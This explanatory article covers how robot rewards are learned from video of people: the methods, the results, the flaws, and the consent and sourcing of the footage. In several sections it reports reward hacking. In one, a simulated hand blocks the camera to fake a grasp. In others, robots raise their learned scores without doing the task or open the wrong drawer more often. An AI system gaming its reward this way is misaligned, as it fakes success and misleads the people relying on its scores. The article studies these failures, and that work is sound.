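# Learning robot rewards from video of everyday human activity, and the values such rewards carry

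## What does it mean to learn a reward from video of people?

Reward learning from human video trains robots using recordings of people doing ordinary things, such as cooking, tidying a room or packing boxes. Researchers use the recordings to fit a model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images, and the robot then practises or plans its movements to raise that score. Some of the recordings come from volunteers or workers who wore cameras on their heads, some from people who filmed short clips on request, and some from websites. The approach is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Researchers use human video mostly because it is more plentiful than recordings of robots. But a score learned from people's behaviour can only be as good a guide as that behaviour, and it is unclear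 whether footage of daily life shows what people want or only what they usually do.

### A robot and a drawer

Someone wants a robot arm to close a kitchen drawer. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its camera and joint readings into its next movement, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The *reward* is a number that scores the robot's behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. The simplest reward for this job is 1 at the moment the drawer closes and 0 at all other times.

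Under that reward nearly everything the robot does earns 0, including the useful things. Reaching for the drawer front earns no more than waving at the ceiling. The difference lies in how much reward is likely to follow, and a *value function* estimates exactly that, the total future reward from a given situation. In symbols:

V(s_t) = E[R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …]

Here s_t is the situation at time t, each R is the reward at one step, E is the average over possible futures under the current policy, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the value is 0.9 when the drawer is certain to close on the next step and about 0.35 when closing it will take ten more steps.

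"Value" here means a forecast of a score, whereas moral value means what people hold to be good, right or worth wanting. The shared word causes a good deal of confusion. If the drawer were about to shut on a child's fingers, the value function above would still be close to its maximum, because the reward does not account for injury to the child.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that a large set of rewards usually fits the same behaviour. For example, if the reward is always 0, any way of handling a drawer is optimal. They still thought the reward worth having because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable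 definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A policy for moving one arm is of little use to an arm of another length, but the reward "the drawer is shut" works for both.

### Why engineers do not just write the reward down

If a robot is rewarded only when the drawer is closed, it may have nothing to learn from. It starts with more or less random movements, which may never close the drawer, so every attempt scores 0. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a signal of final success cannot distinguish a movement that advances the task from one that undoes it. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

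So engineers add partial credit, which is easy to get wrong. If the robot earns a point for every second its gripper touches the drawer front, a robot that leans on the drawer forever will outscore one that shuts it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts design rewards and found them making this general kind of mistake. The experts judged how good each single step was, while the learning algorithm maximises the total over all steps. Trial and error seems to be the normal practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, of the self-driving teams contacted for its review, all eight that described their process said they had adjusted the reward by hand until the car drove acceptably. Driving also shows a second difficulty. A driver balances several aims at once, and it can be hard to write down how much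 of one is worth giving up for another. Abbeel and Ng gave this as a reason for learning from an expert instead in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Language models now write reward code, often far better than people do, which has eased the problem but not solved it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight passed the code check, but the success rates of the resulting robots ranged from 0% to 89%. In another of the paper's tasks, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy did well on the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

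### Few robots, many people

If rewards are hard to write, a robot can learn from examples instead. The best examples would be recordings of robots doing the job well, including their motor commands, but these are slow to make. Usually a person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) through every motion of a task, again and again. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) put the largest such dataset then reported at about one year of data, compared with some 35,000 years of video on YouTube. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) counts about 20,000 hours of publicly available robot recordings in total. By contrast, a single release of egocentric video (filmed by a camera the person acting wears, usually on the head) holds 100,405 hours from 14,228 factory workers, and one collection gathered from the web holds a million hours.

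Cost explains much of the gap. Even a cheap teleoperation station costs around $20,000, and somebody has to operate it for as long as it records. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), an hour of one person's labour yields about 14 minutes of teleoperated demonstration or about 45 minutes of video of that person doing the task by hand. People also work faster than teleoperated robots, so the difference in finished examples is larger, with 38 from teleoperation and 214 by hand. Video from the web costs nothing to film, though someone still has to filter and label it, and it is cheap partly because nobody asked or paid the people in it.

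### Copying the movement or scoring the result

Researchers can use a video of a person closing a drawer in two broad ways. One is *imitation*, which means training the policy to reproduce what the person did. This is straightforward with robot recordings, because they contain the commands to copy. A video of a person contains no commands, so researchers estimate the hand positions in each frame and translate them into gripper positions.

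This translation runs into the *embodiment gap*, the difference in body, viewpoint and possible movements between a human and a robot. A person with a pan in each hand can shut the drawer with a hip, which the robot doesn't have. The robot may also have two fingers instead of five, and its camera may be on a wrist or a tripod instead of a forehead. Force is most of the problem with a sticky drawer, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that pictures alone cannot fully determine the forces involved.

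Goldberg doubts that anyone will soon recover finger and object motion from two-dimensional video precisely enough for robots to learn from it. More recent results from Ma and colleagues suggest that rough estimates can still be very useful. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video from the web-gathered collection, using estimated hand motion in place of robot commands, and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. After both received the same further training on 1,500 robot demonstrations, the model that began with human video performed better, especially on unfamiliar tasks. It still needed the robot demonstrations to adapt what it had learned to a particular machine.

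*Reward learning* instead uses the video to learn a score for what the robot's movements bring about, and leaves the choice of movements to the robot. For example, *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) fits a model to egocentric video that predicts how the objects in a task will move from one frame to the next, and rewards the robot when the objects in front of it move that way. It doesn't matter whether a hip, hand or gripper pushes a drawer, as long as the drawer slides in. Many other methods learn a value function directly from the video, and some learn a *progress reward*, an estimate of how far a task has advanced.

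An early experiment tried both approaches on the drawer. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network to judge whether two videos show the same task. The human clips came from Something-Something V2, a crowd-sourced collection of people performing simple actions with objects, rather than from YouTube, as the title and introduction might suggest. The researchers then gave the network one clip of a person closing a drawer. A second model predicted the video that each of many possible movements of a simulated robot arm would produce, and the arm carried out the movement whose predicted result best matched the result in the clip. None of the network's same-task training examples had shown a drawer closing. Random movement closed the drawer 20% of the time, a policy trained by imitation 0%, and planning with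 the learned reward between 29% and 67%, depending on the training videos and on the clip that specified the task.

That result is less impressive than it looks. The imitation policy had only 120 robot demonstrations per task, where such methods often use thousands, and it ended up repeating a single movement whatever the clip showed. The human clips also didn't help with the drawer. The 67% came from a version trained only on robot videos, and because that version almost never managed to turn a tap, Chen and colleagues suspect that it was heading for the same part of the table regardless of the task. Across the three tasks together, though, the human clips did help, raising average success from 33% to as much as 55%.

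Scoring results narrows the embodiment gap but does not close it, because a model trained on pictures of hands must score pictures of a gripper. A physical robot trying to shut a toy kitchen door succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts with an older reward trained only on human clips, slightly worse than with random movement. It succeeded in 13 of 20 with a reward from Chen and colleagues that was trained on both robot videos and clips of six human tasks.

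### What training does to a flaw

Suppose one demonstration in a hundred shows somebody slamming the drawer. A robot that imitates the whole set will slam it now and then, at something like the rate in the examples. Now suppose that the fault is in the reward, and slamming scores slightly higher than closing gently. Training looks for whatever scores highest, so slamming may become the robot's normal way of closing drawers. A reward can even give high marks to behaviour that appears in no video at all, and practice can find it. (A fault that runs through every demonstration is another matter; imitation will reproduce that one faithfully.)

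*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2017, in which people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen although the hand held nothing. Adding visual cues for depth stopped that trick. A reward learned from video also depends on how things look. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot was trained on scores from a vision-language model, an AI system that handles images and text together. The robot's predicted reward rose steadily although it never completed the task.

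A robot can also make a particular error more often even as its success rate rises, which makes the flaw harder to notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model based on more than human video. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts.

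The arithmetic behind this is short. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy, and the ideal result then has a known form:

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Here τ is one attempt at the task, π₀(τ) is how likely the starting policy was to produce it, π*(τ) is how likely the trained policy is to produce it, r(τ) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiment the robot began with about 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. With invented scores of 0.7 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for any other failure, and with β at 0.5, the formula gives 33% successes, 27% wrong drawers and 40% other failures. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the other failures it replaces.

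This is also why testing a reward on recorded examples can make it look more reliable than it is. Robometer separated successes from failures well overall because most failures were obvious, but it barely separated right drawers from wrong ones. More generally, Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) explain in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward can be accurate on test data and still lead to a poor policy, mainly because training moves the robot towards behaviour that those data hardly cover. They also prove that a low enough expected error limits the damage. Luo and colleagues almost eliminated the rise in wrong drawers by scoring each attempt on altered images, with every object that the instruction did not name put back in its place. But they made that repair for one kind of mistake, which they had already found.

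A reward learned from video of people can have four kinds of problem. Errors in the descriptions or timings of the footage can cause errors in the score. If the people and homes on camera are an uneven sample, the score may suit some households better than others. It may also favour habits, which people can keep up after they have stopped wanting the result. Finally, the people on camera may never have agreed to this use of their recordings.

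## How is video turned into a reward?

Video doesn't come with reward scores, so researchers have to pick a quantity that a computer can work out from the frames, train a model to estimate it, and use the estimate as the robot's reward. The choice of quantity largely determines which flaws in the footage affect the robot. Since 2021 researchers have tried at least five: whether two clips show the same task, how many frames remain until the end of a clip, which objects people handle together, which way an object will move next, and how far a task has advanced. Using any of them relies on trusting somebody's judgement, though often not that of the person on camera.

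### Do two clips show the same task?

The network that Chen and colleagues used on the drawer goes by the name DVD, for Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator. It takes two videos and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes that number towards 1 when both videos show the same task. The training examples come in threes: a clip d, a second clip d⁺ of the same task, and a clip d⁻ of a different task. Each has an even chance of being a robot video, so the network often has to match a gripper with a hand. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

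L = −E[log R(d, d⁺) + log(1 − R(d, d⁻))]

where R is the network's output and E is the average over many such threes. An output of 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.2 for the other gives a loss of 0.33, while an output of 0.5 for both gives 1.39. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but only the version with it makes sense as something to minimise.) After training, the reward for an attempt is simply R applied to the robot's video and a person's clip of the task.

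The labels come from Something-Something V2, which sorts its 220,837 clips into 174 categories, such as "Closing something". Chen and colleagues used up to 15 of these categories. Adding the human clips to the robot videos raised success by about 20 percentage points on average in simulated scenes with new colours, camera angles and layouts. Across their experiments, the researchers put the gain at 15 to 20 points. They also tested a physical arm on pushing a tissue box to the left, a task missing from the training data. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts when DVD had trained on six human tasks, and in 6 or 8 of 20 when DVD had trained on robot video alone. More human video did not always help, as the arm succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with twelve human tasks.

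DVD's rewards depend on how people defined the action categories. Slamming a drawer shut and easing it shut both count as "Closing something", so training on these labels doesn't lead the network to score one above the other. The labels also don't record whether anyone wanted the drawer closed.

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, replaced the list of categories with ordinary language. They took an existing network, S3D, that had learned from HowTo100M, a collection of narrated clips scraped from YouTube. S3D turns a video or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training places a clip close to the words that go with it. The robot receives nothing until its attempt ends at step T, and then it receives

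r_T = z_d · z_v

Here z_v and z_d are the embeddings of the robot's video and of the task, which the user can describe in a sentence ("robot closing green drawer") or show in a video. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the products, so the reward tends to be larger when the embeddings point in similar directions.

In simulation, robots trained on this reward did two to three times as well as robots trained with two older inverse reinforcement learning methods, before any of them had practised with the true task reward. Each method learned from a single demonstration or description, though the older two normally need many. A larger limitation is that Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then used the true task reward to pick the best version of the policy. That reward isn't available in a real kitchen, where they suggest a person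 would have to watch the robot's progress instead.

When the task description is a video, the score also reflects how the task is done. In one demonstration, a simulated arm twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The robot trained on this clip missed the handle but still twirled its wrist, and got the door open by pushing near the hinge. That demonstration came from a robot, but a clip of a person could presumably pass on personal quirks too. What RoboCLIP's embeddings capture about an activity also depends partly on what the narrators of the HowTo100M videos thought worth mentioning as they did it.

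### How many frames are left?

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method that needs no labels or narration. VIP learns from part of Ego4D, a collection of first-person video that volunteers recorded, and treats each stretch of video as an attempt to reach its last frame.

During training every frame earns a reward of −1 until the last frame, the goal, which earns 0. The value function then adds up the rewards still to come. With a discount γ of 0.9, a frame three steps before the goal has the value

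V = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71

The value is −1 one step before the goal, −1.9 two steps before it, and about −6.5 ten steps before it. It is effectively a negative count of the remaining steps, and it never falls below −10 because more distant steps have less weight. The values of neighbouring frames satisfy V(now) = −1 + γV(next). With γ = 0.9, the value three steps before the goal is −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71.

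VIP does not use a separate network to output this value. It trains one network, φ, that turns an image into an embedding, and defines the value of an image o for a goal image g as minus the straight-line distance between their embeddings:

V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

Ideally, then, a frame three steps from the goal ends up 2.71 units away from it. Learning a value function for good behaviour normally requires a record of the actions taken, which video lacks. Ma and colleagues avoid this requirement by rewriting the problem in an equivalent form, known as its dual, that doesn't involve actions. The resulting procedure pulls the first and last frames of a stretch of video together while penalising neighbouring frames that break the rule above, which forces the frames in between to spread out along the way.

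To use VIP on a robot, somebody supplies a picture of the finished job. The robot's reward at each step is the change in distance to that picture:

R_t = ‖φ(o_t) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o_{t+1}) − φ(g)‖

If the distance goes from 4 to 2.5 to 1, the robot receives a reward of 1.5 for each step. If it then undoes the last step, it loses 1.5. Without discounting, the rewards over a whole attempt add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

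The method assumes, in the researchers' words, that "human videos naturally contain goal-directed behavior". That is plausible for a clip of somebody washing a plate from start to finish. But the training procedure picks stretches of video at random and treats the last frame of each as the goal, even if the person was only halfway through reaching for a sponge. The value function therefore rates later frames above earlier ones because they come later, regardless of whether anyone wanted the later state. This matters less than it might, because the user sets the robot's goal with a picture, and the footage only informs the estimate of how far away that goal is.

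Ma and colleagues tested VIP on twelve tasks in a simulated kitchen, each from three camera angles. A robot that planned its movements with the VIP reward succeeded about 30% of the time, and 44% of the time when the planner could try more movements. With rewards from other image networks, letting the planner try more movements often made the robot do worse, a sign of reward hacking.

On a physical arm, they collected about 20 robot demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained a policy to copy them, using the reward to decide how much each step counted. Each step was weighted by exp(τR), where R is its reward and τ is a constant. With τ at 1, a step with a reward of 1.5 counts about four and a half times as much as a step with a reward of zero. The resulting policies closed a drawer in 100% of attempts, pushed a bottle in 90%, placed a melon in 60% and folded a towel in 90%. Plain imitation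 with the same image network succeeded in 50%, 50%, 10% and 20%. Although each figure comes from only ten attempts, the gap is at least 40 percentage points on every task. But the robot did not practise, so it had no chance to find behaviour that earned a high reward without completing the task.

### Which objects do people use together?

A robot learning to wash a plate may turn the tap on and off hundreds of times before it happens to do so with a plate in the sink. To shorten that search, Nagarajan and Grauman, in *Shaping embodied agent behavior with activity-context priors from egocentric video*, reward a robot for bringing together things that people handle together in video footage, whatever its current task.

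The footage is 55 hours of EPIC-KITCHENS, which volunteers recorded in their own kitchens. In every frame, software finds the objects that the person's hands are using and ignores whatever merely stands in the background. For each pair of objects i and j, S_v(i, j) is the fraction of frames in clip v in which both are in use. The compatibility score is object i's total with j, divided by its total with all other objects:

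φ(i, j) = Σ_v S_v(i, j) / Σ_v Σ_k S_v(i, k)

(This φ is a score and is unrelated to VIP's network.) If the totals for a pan are 6 with the stove, 3 with the sink and 1 with a bottle, the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The simulated robot keeps a list, M, of the objects it has put down within half a metre of each other. When it uses object o, for example by turning on a tap, it earns

R_φ = Σ φ(o′, o), summed over the objects o′ that M lists near o

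Turning on the tap with a pan in the sink therefore earns more than turning it on over an empty sink. Only the first use of each kind earns this bonus, which stops the robot from turning the tap on and off repeatedly to collect more reward. The bonus is added to the task reward, which is 10 for success and −0.01 for every other step.

Nagarajan and Grauman tried the bonus on seven chores in simulated kitchens that the robot had not trained in. It helped most with long chores. The robot put food in the fridge and shut the door in 26% of attempts, compared with 14% for the best rival method, and put an object away in a drawer in 12%, compared with 3%. It threw something in the bin in only 13% of attempts, while a robot rewarded for seeing new objects did so in 25%. The authors attribute this to the chore needing little more than carrying one object to one place. Scores based on which objects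 appear near each other in still photographs did better than the video scores on the fridge chore, at 33%, but hardly helped with the drawer.

The implicit assumption is that objects belong together if people handle them together. That is sensible for a knife and a chopping board, but the count would also link a frying pan and a phone if enough people scrolled while they cooked, because it is based on contact, regardless of purpose. The consequences are probably mild, since the task reward still defines success.

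### Which way will it move next?

Verghese and Atkeson reward a robot when objects move the way they usually move in videos of people. For a given task, such as opening a microwave, they collect clips with a matching label from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Software marks the relevant objects and tracks a grid of points on them. Because the camera is worn on the head, the software then subtracts the average movement of the background. A network learns to predict each point's position in the next frame from the image, the points and how much of the clip has passed.

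When the robot practises, the same software tracks points on the objects in front of it, and the reward compares each point's predicted movement with its observed movement:

r_t = Σ max( (Δp_pred · Δp_obs) / (‖Δp_pred‖ ‖Δp_obs‖), 0 )

The sum runs over the points. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. If the network predicts that a point will move 3 pixels right and 4 down, and it actually moves 4 right and 3 down, the point contributes 24/25, or 0.96. It contributes the same if it moves 8 right and 6 down, because only the direction counts. At any one step, slamming a door therefore scores as well as closing it gently.

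Because the reward is a maximum with 0, the robot isn't penalized for moving an object the wrong way. In principle, it could therefore collect reward by rocking a door back and forth, whereas with VIP the rewards for opening and closing the door cancel out. The robot had little opportunity to do this in the practice sessions, because it started from a policy trained on 10 teleoperated demonstrations, learned only corrections to that policy, and had 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. Its success rate rose from 45% to 76.7% for opening a microwave, from 45% to 73.3% for folding a cloth, and from 40% to 56.7% for wiping a counter. The microwave figure varied a lot between the three training runs.

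Verghese and Atkeson ran the same test with VIP, which lowered the robot's success rates to 23.3%, 8.3% and 21.7%. In one microwave attempt, the robot missed the handle and pulled back its empty gripper. VIP still gave it some reward, while the motion-based reward stayed at zero because the door had not moved. In one of the cloth runs, the robot trained with VIP learned to skip picking up the first corner and go straight to the opposite one, where the gripper ends up at the end of the task. This matched the arm's position in the goal picture but left the cloth where it was.

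VIP reached 90% success at folding a towel, probably mainly because Ma and colleagues used the reward to choose which parts of good demonstrations to copy. Here, the robot could act on errors in the reward, though the setups also differ in many other ways. VIP was also at a disadvantage because it is a general model that needs only a goal picture, while the motion predictor had trained on clips of the task being tested. Another practical advantage of the motion-based reward is that a pause in a human clip disturbs it at only one step, whereas in VIP the pause lowers the value of every earlier frame.

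Verghese and Atkeson describe their reward as a model of human preferences. They also say the network learns "how objects tend to move at each step in the task". The two descriptions agree only if people usually move things the way they would prefer to. If most people in the footage let the microwave door swing into the wall, the network would learn to predict that, and the robot would earn reward for doing the same.

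### How far along is the task?

By 2026 many researchers had turned to vision-language models, which can score a robot's performance on a task described in words. These models still need examples of what counts as progress, and most of those examples now come from robots.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (everything the instruction asked for). Their training set has 45,072 scored robot episodes and no video of people. Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers made examples of failure by cutting successful videos short or by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for that instruction but a low score if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. Other AI models wrote and checked the new instructions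 and scores, and people then checked every example in the test set.

The error measure is the average gap between the model's score and the correct one, so giving a 4 to an attempt that deserves a 5 is an error of 1. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665 over 2,831 test episodes. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had 0.691, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had 0.906. Those models are from 2025, and today's may well do better. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without the manufactured failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, which strongly suggests that a model learns little about failure from successes alone.

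A physical robot arm that practiced with RoboReward's scores improved from 5% to 50% success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged each attempt instead, the robot reached 75% and 90%.

Robometer, the model that led Luo and colleagues' robot to open more wrong drawers, works frame by frame. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, start from demonstrations by competent operators and label frame t of a video with T frames as

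p_t = t/T

so the fourth of eight frames counts as half done. The model learns to output this number. That makes Robometer a progress reward in the plainest sense, with time standing in for progress. It has the obvious weakness that a failed attempt also takes time, and nobody can say how much progress its frames deserve.

Liang and colleagues therefore add comparisons. The model receives two videos and one instruction and has to pick the video that shows the task done better. Some pairs contain a success and a failure, and some contain a video of the right task and a video of the wrong one. Others contain a video and a copy that runs backwards for part of the way, as though the robot were undoing its work.

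The comparisons matter more than the usual tests suggest. A version of the model trained only on progress labels tracked successful videos well, with a correlation of 0.93 between its output and elapsed time. But it was poor at ranking failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same test. These scores are correlations, so they can't be compared with RoboReward's average error. On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. Training with RoboReward raised it only to 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object.

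Human video is a small part of Robometer's training set. Of the 1,059,370 recordings, 37,030, or about 3.5%, are EPIC-KITCHENS clips, and a few other sources pair human and robot recordings of the same tasks. Liang and colleagues considered the descriptions and end times of the kitchen clips too noisy for progress labels, so they used those clips only in comparisons. The kitchen clips do not include graded attempts, so they can't be used to compare good attempts with bad ones. The model can learn from them only that a clip fits its own description better than another one, and that it should be rated higher played forwards than backwards. Preferring the forward version relies on the same assumption as VIP, that people's actions lead to something worthwhile.

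Both models also depend on human judgments from outside the footage. The researchers wrote RoboReward's scoring rules, which compare the final state with the instruction. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer can therefore still earn a 5 if the instruction didn't mention the glass. For Robometer, someone looked at ten recordings from each source and marked the frame at which the task seemed finished, because operators often kept recording afterwards. This took about two minutes per source. Liang and colleagues add that the model cannot detect contact forces and has not been trained to recognise dangerous situations.

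### How much does the human footage contribute?

The best evidence comes from experiments that removed the human footage. When Chen and colleagues did this with DVD, the reward handled new scenes and tasks clearly less well. Nagarajan and Grauman ran a similar test by giving every pair of objects the same compatibility score. Success fell from 26% to 7% on the fridge chore and from 12% to 2% on the drawer chore, though both results come from a simulator.

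The evidence for VIP is less direct. Ma and colleagues also trained a version on only the robot demonstrations, about 20 for each task. It failed every time, and the arm's safety system usually had to stop it. This shows that 20 demonstrations are too few to learn such a reward from, but not that human video is better than an equal amount of other video. Human video also isn't enough without a suitable method. An older network called R3M learned from the same Ego4D clips, but robots that used it for their rewards never placed the melon or folded the towel. Verghese and Atkeson's reward comes from human clips alone and improved performance on all three physical tasks, but their main comparison was with VIP, which also learned from human video.

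The newest models make the best general-purpose rewards but provide the least evidence about whether human video helps. RoboReward's success is no evidence for it, since its reward training used no human video. The main Robometer experiments removed the comparisons and the failed attempts but left the human clips in, so they did not isolate the clips' effect. Liang and colleagues mention an early trial in which training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped the model to score robot videos. Another egocentric collection, EgoDex, did not help, and they suspect that the cluttered and varied kitchens made the difference. In their 2026 review of robot learning from egocentric video, Wang and colleagues include studies that mix such video with other data, but warn that this does not mean the reported gains come from the egocentric video alone.

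## Where does the footage come from, and what were the people in it told?

Most of the rewards in the previous section came from footage that paid actors or volunteers had agreed to make. RoboCLIP, which builds on YouTube video, is the clear exception. In 2026, robotics companies are building collections far larger than the volunteers' recordings, and it is often harder to find out what the people in these collections knew.

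### Copied from YouTube

For *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) used the advice site WikiHow to pick 23,611 tasks that involve handling physical things, such as pruning a tree. They searched YouTube for each task with "how to" in front of it and, from the top 200 results, kept videos that had English subtitles, at least 100 views and a length of no more than 2,000 seconds. This produced 1.22 million videos totalling 134,472 hours, or about 15 years. No step in the procedure involved asking the people shown for permission. Most of them had at least made their video for an audience. In a random sample of 100 videos, 71 were instructional, 12 were video diaries and 7 were reviews or advertisements.

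Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected ten-second YouTube clips of 400 human actions, and later editions cover 700. DeepMind, which paid for the work, publishes the web addresses and timings of the clips, so if an uploader deletes a video or makes it private, new users can no longer fetch it. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, report that about 11% of the original training clips had gone by October 2020. They treated the loss as a shortage of clips and searched YouTube for new examples of the 123 rarest actions. The uploader isn't always the person on camera, for example in clips of "baby waking up" and "photobombing", two of the actions they searched for.

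Researchers in this field commonly copy video from YouTube. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced 104 video datasets to their sources and found that 71% of the video came from YouTube. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even when the uploader has chosen a permissive licence, though whether such terms are enforceable is an open legal question. People who reuse a dataset may never learn of restrictions like this, because the dataset's own licence may not mention them. Measured by hours, 33% of the video was in datasets whose licences ruled out commercial use, but 99% came at least partly from sources that restricted such use. Video creators have sued Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States, alleging that the companies trained on YouTube videos unlawfully.

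Tracing the video used to train the vision-language models that now score many robots is even harder, because developers seldom publish a list of what they used. RoboReward's own training, for example, included no video of people, but the model it started from may have learned from a lot of it. Longpre and colleagues noted the same lack of disclosure for models that generate video.

The million-hour web collection mentioned earlier is HumanNet (Deng and Zhou, 2026). To collect the videos, software expands a list of search terms and crawls video platforms, sometimes a whole channel at a time. Deng and Zhou add existing open datasets and their own recordings to this scraped video, so some of the people in HumanNet may have agreed to be recorded. The process includes a privacy review but no step for asking the people in the web videos for permission. Deng and Zhou acknowledge that the footage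 may show identifiable people, homes and "activities that were not originally intended for machine-learning reuse".

### Acted for pay

For *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, because hardly anyone uploads videos of ordinary activities, such as opening a fridge, to YouTube. Some workers wrote short scripts about everyday activities, and others filmed themselves acting the scripts out at home. The resulting collection, Charades, has 9,848 videos showing 267 people.

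In a pilot, no worker took the job until the pay reached $3 a video, so these workers could evidently say no. The researchers later cut the base pay to $1 by adding bonuses for signing up, for recruiting a friend and for every fifteenth video. Each video cost about $1.50, including bonuses and checking. More than 15% of the videos show more than one person, although the pay went to the worker who submitted the video.

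Something-Something, the source of the human clips in the drawer experiment, began in much the same way. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers captions with gaps, such as "Dropping something into something" (*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, 2017). Each worker chose the objects, filmed the action for a few seconds, filled in the gaps and was paid if the clip passed inspection. The first version had 108,499 clips from 1,133 workers.

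The start-up TwentyBN collected the clips, and the chip company Qualcomm has taken over distributing them. Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* lists 220,847 clips from more than 1,300 people, available for research. Consent to being filmed is clearer for these clips than for anything from YouTube, but a worker who closed a drawer in one of them did so because the caption called for it.

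### Recorded by volunteers

For *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), Damen, Doughty and colleagues asked 32 unpaid participants in four cities to wear a head-mounted camera whenever they entered their own kitchens over three consecutive days. The researchers asked them to be alone while recording and to remove portraits, mirrors and anything else that could identify them. The participants later watched their own videos and described aloud what they had been doing, so they knew what was in the footage they were giving the researchers. The resulting dataset, EPIC-KITCHENS, has 55 hours of video, and a later edition has about 100 hours.

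Ego4D needed more elaborate rules, because its 931 camera wearers recorded at work and in public as well as at home, for one to ten hours at a time. Facebook and 13 universities ran the project. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ego4D* that each partner wrote its own privacy policy, so the details differ between sites. In general, the wearers gave informed consent and could ask questions, withdraw at any time, and review their video and remove parts of it. Filming took place either in a controlled setting with the consent of everyone taking part, or in public, in which case the team blurred faces and other identifying details. For 612 of the 3,670 hours, participants agreed to leave their faces visible.

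A project that uses Ego4D can still rely on scraped video. The release includes ready-made numerical summaries of the footage for researchers who lack the computing power to process it all, and the network that produced them was trained on Kinetics, a scraped dataset.

### Bought by the hour

Ego4D took two years to assemble. Robotics companies now want much more video than it contains, partly because training on such video improves robots' performance. 易 (2026) covered this market for the Chinese business site Huxiu in November 2026, in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (roughly, "Ten yuan an hour, and she sold herself to the robots"). The article reports that NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 robot model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person human video, along with other data. In a test on 72 tasks, the robot completed an average of 50% of a task when trained without the human video and 70% when trained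 with all of it.

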